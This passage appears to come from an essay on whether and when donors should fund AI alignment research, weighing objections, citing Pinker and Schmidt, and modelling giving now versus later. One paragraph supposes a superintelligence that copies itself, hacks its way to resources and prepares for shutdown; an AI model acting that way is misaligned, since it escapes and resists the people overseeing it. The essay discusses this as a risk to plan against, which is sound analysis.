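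Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing such failings would prevent many serious harms, but they give several reasons to doubt the conclusion. Scientists who work separately might each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. A defender could call that a human failing too, but then every accident with any technology is a human failing, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Finding out which failings matter most also requires studying how a takeover might happen. And people may be unable to improve enough in time, since with a superintelligent system they might get only one chance.

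The objection gives no reason to ignore AI catastrophe, but it still helps funders choose between grants to prevent it. If a company already knows about a fault and releases its model anyway, paying another researcher to describe the fault is less useful than paying for a law, an inspector or protection for whistleblowers.

A related argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Others note that AI depends on people for electricity and chips. Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and switch the computers off. By 2023 he was describing AI as an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

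Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence could copy itself, hack its way to resources and prepare for a shutdown. This follows partly from their definition of superintelligence as something far better than people at nearly every mental task, including planning and persuasion. People might well stop a less capable system. But the better opportunity comes before anyone builds the dangerous system, and to use it people must recognise the danger and agree to hold back. In 2023 no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked for. If there are several chances to stop, donors can pay for tests that show when a system is too dangerous and for negotiations that make stopping possible. The argument therefore favours some alternatives to alignment research, but it doesn't justify doing nothing.

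### Giving now or later

A donor could also invest the $100 million and give it to alignment research in ten years. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, it would grow to $163 million. If the world spends $1 billion a year in the meantime, the stock of research grows from $1 billion to $11 billion, and $163 million adds 0.021 of a doubling. If each doubling still removes 5% of the risk, the gift removes about 0.11% of the risk instead of 0.69%, and the cost per life rises from $73 to about $470.

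The estimate leaves out the chance that dangerous AI arrives before the money does. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive in five years or in twenty. Research funded now can help in both cases, but a gift made in ten years can help only if AI takes twenty. Money given now also matters more if AI arrives in five years, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. When the Global Priorities Project set out to model the value of extra money for AI safety, it similarly expected direct safety work to be best if human-level AI was near, and theory and training to be more important if it was far off.

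Donors have reasons to wait. Researchers will later know more about the systems they need to align, and AI may do much of the work cheaply. More money is also likely to come. Hazell thinks AI safety grantmakers could direct several billion dollars a year, and Zvi expects new donations from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as they become able to sell their shares. If that money arrives faster than good projects do, a gift made during that period will add little.

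For most donors this is a reason to give before the flood. Zvi noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he recommends grants, had too few worthy applications in 2021 but more than it could support in 2025, so extra money was useful at least in 2025. A donor who knows a capable researcher without funding gains nothing by waiting, but one who can only add to a large fund that already can't spend its money quickly loses little by waiting a year, and could use the time to look for such a researcher.
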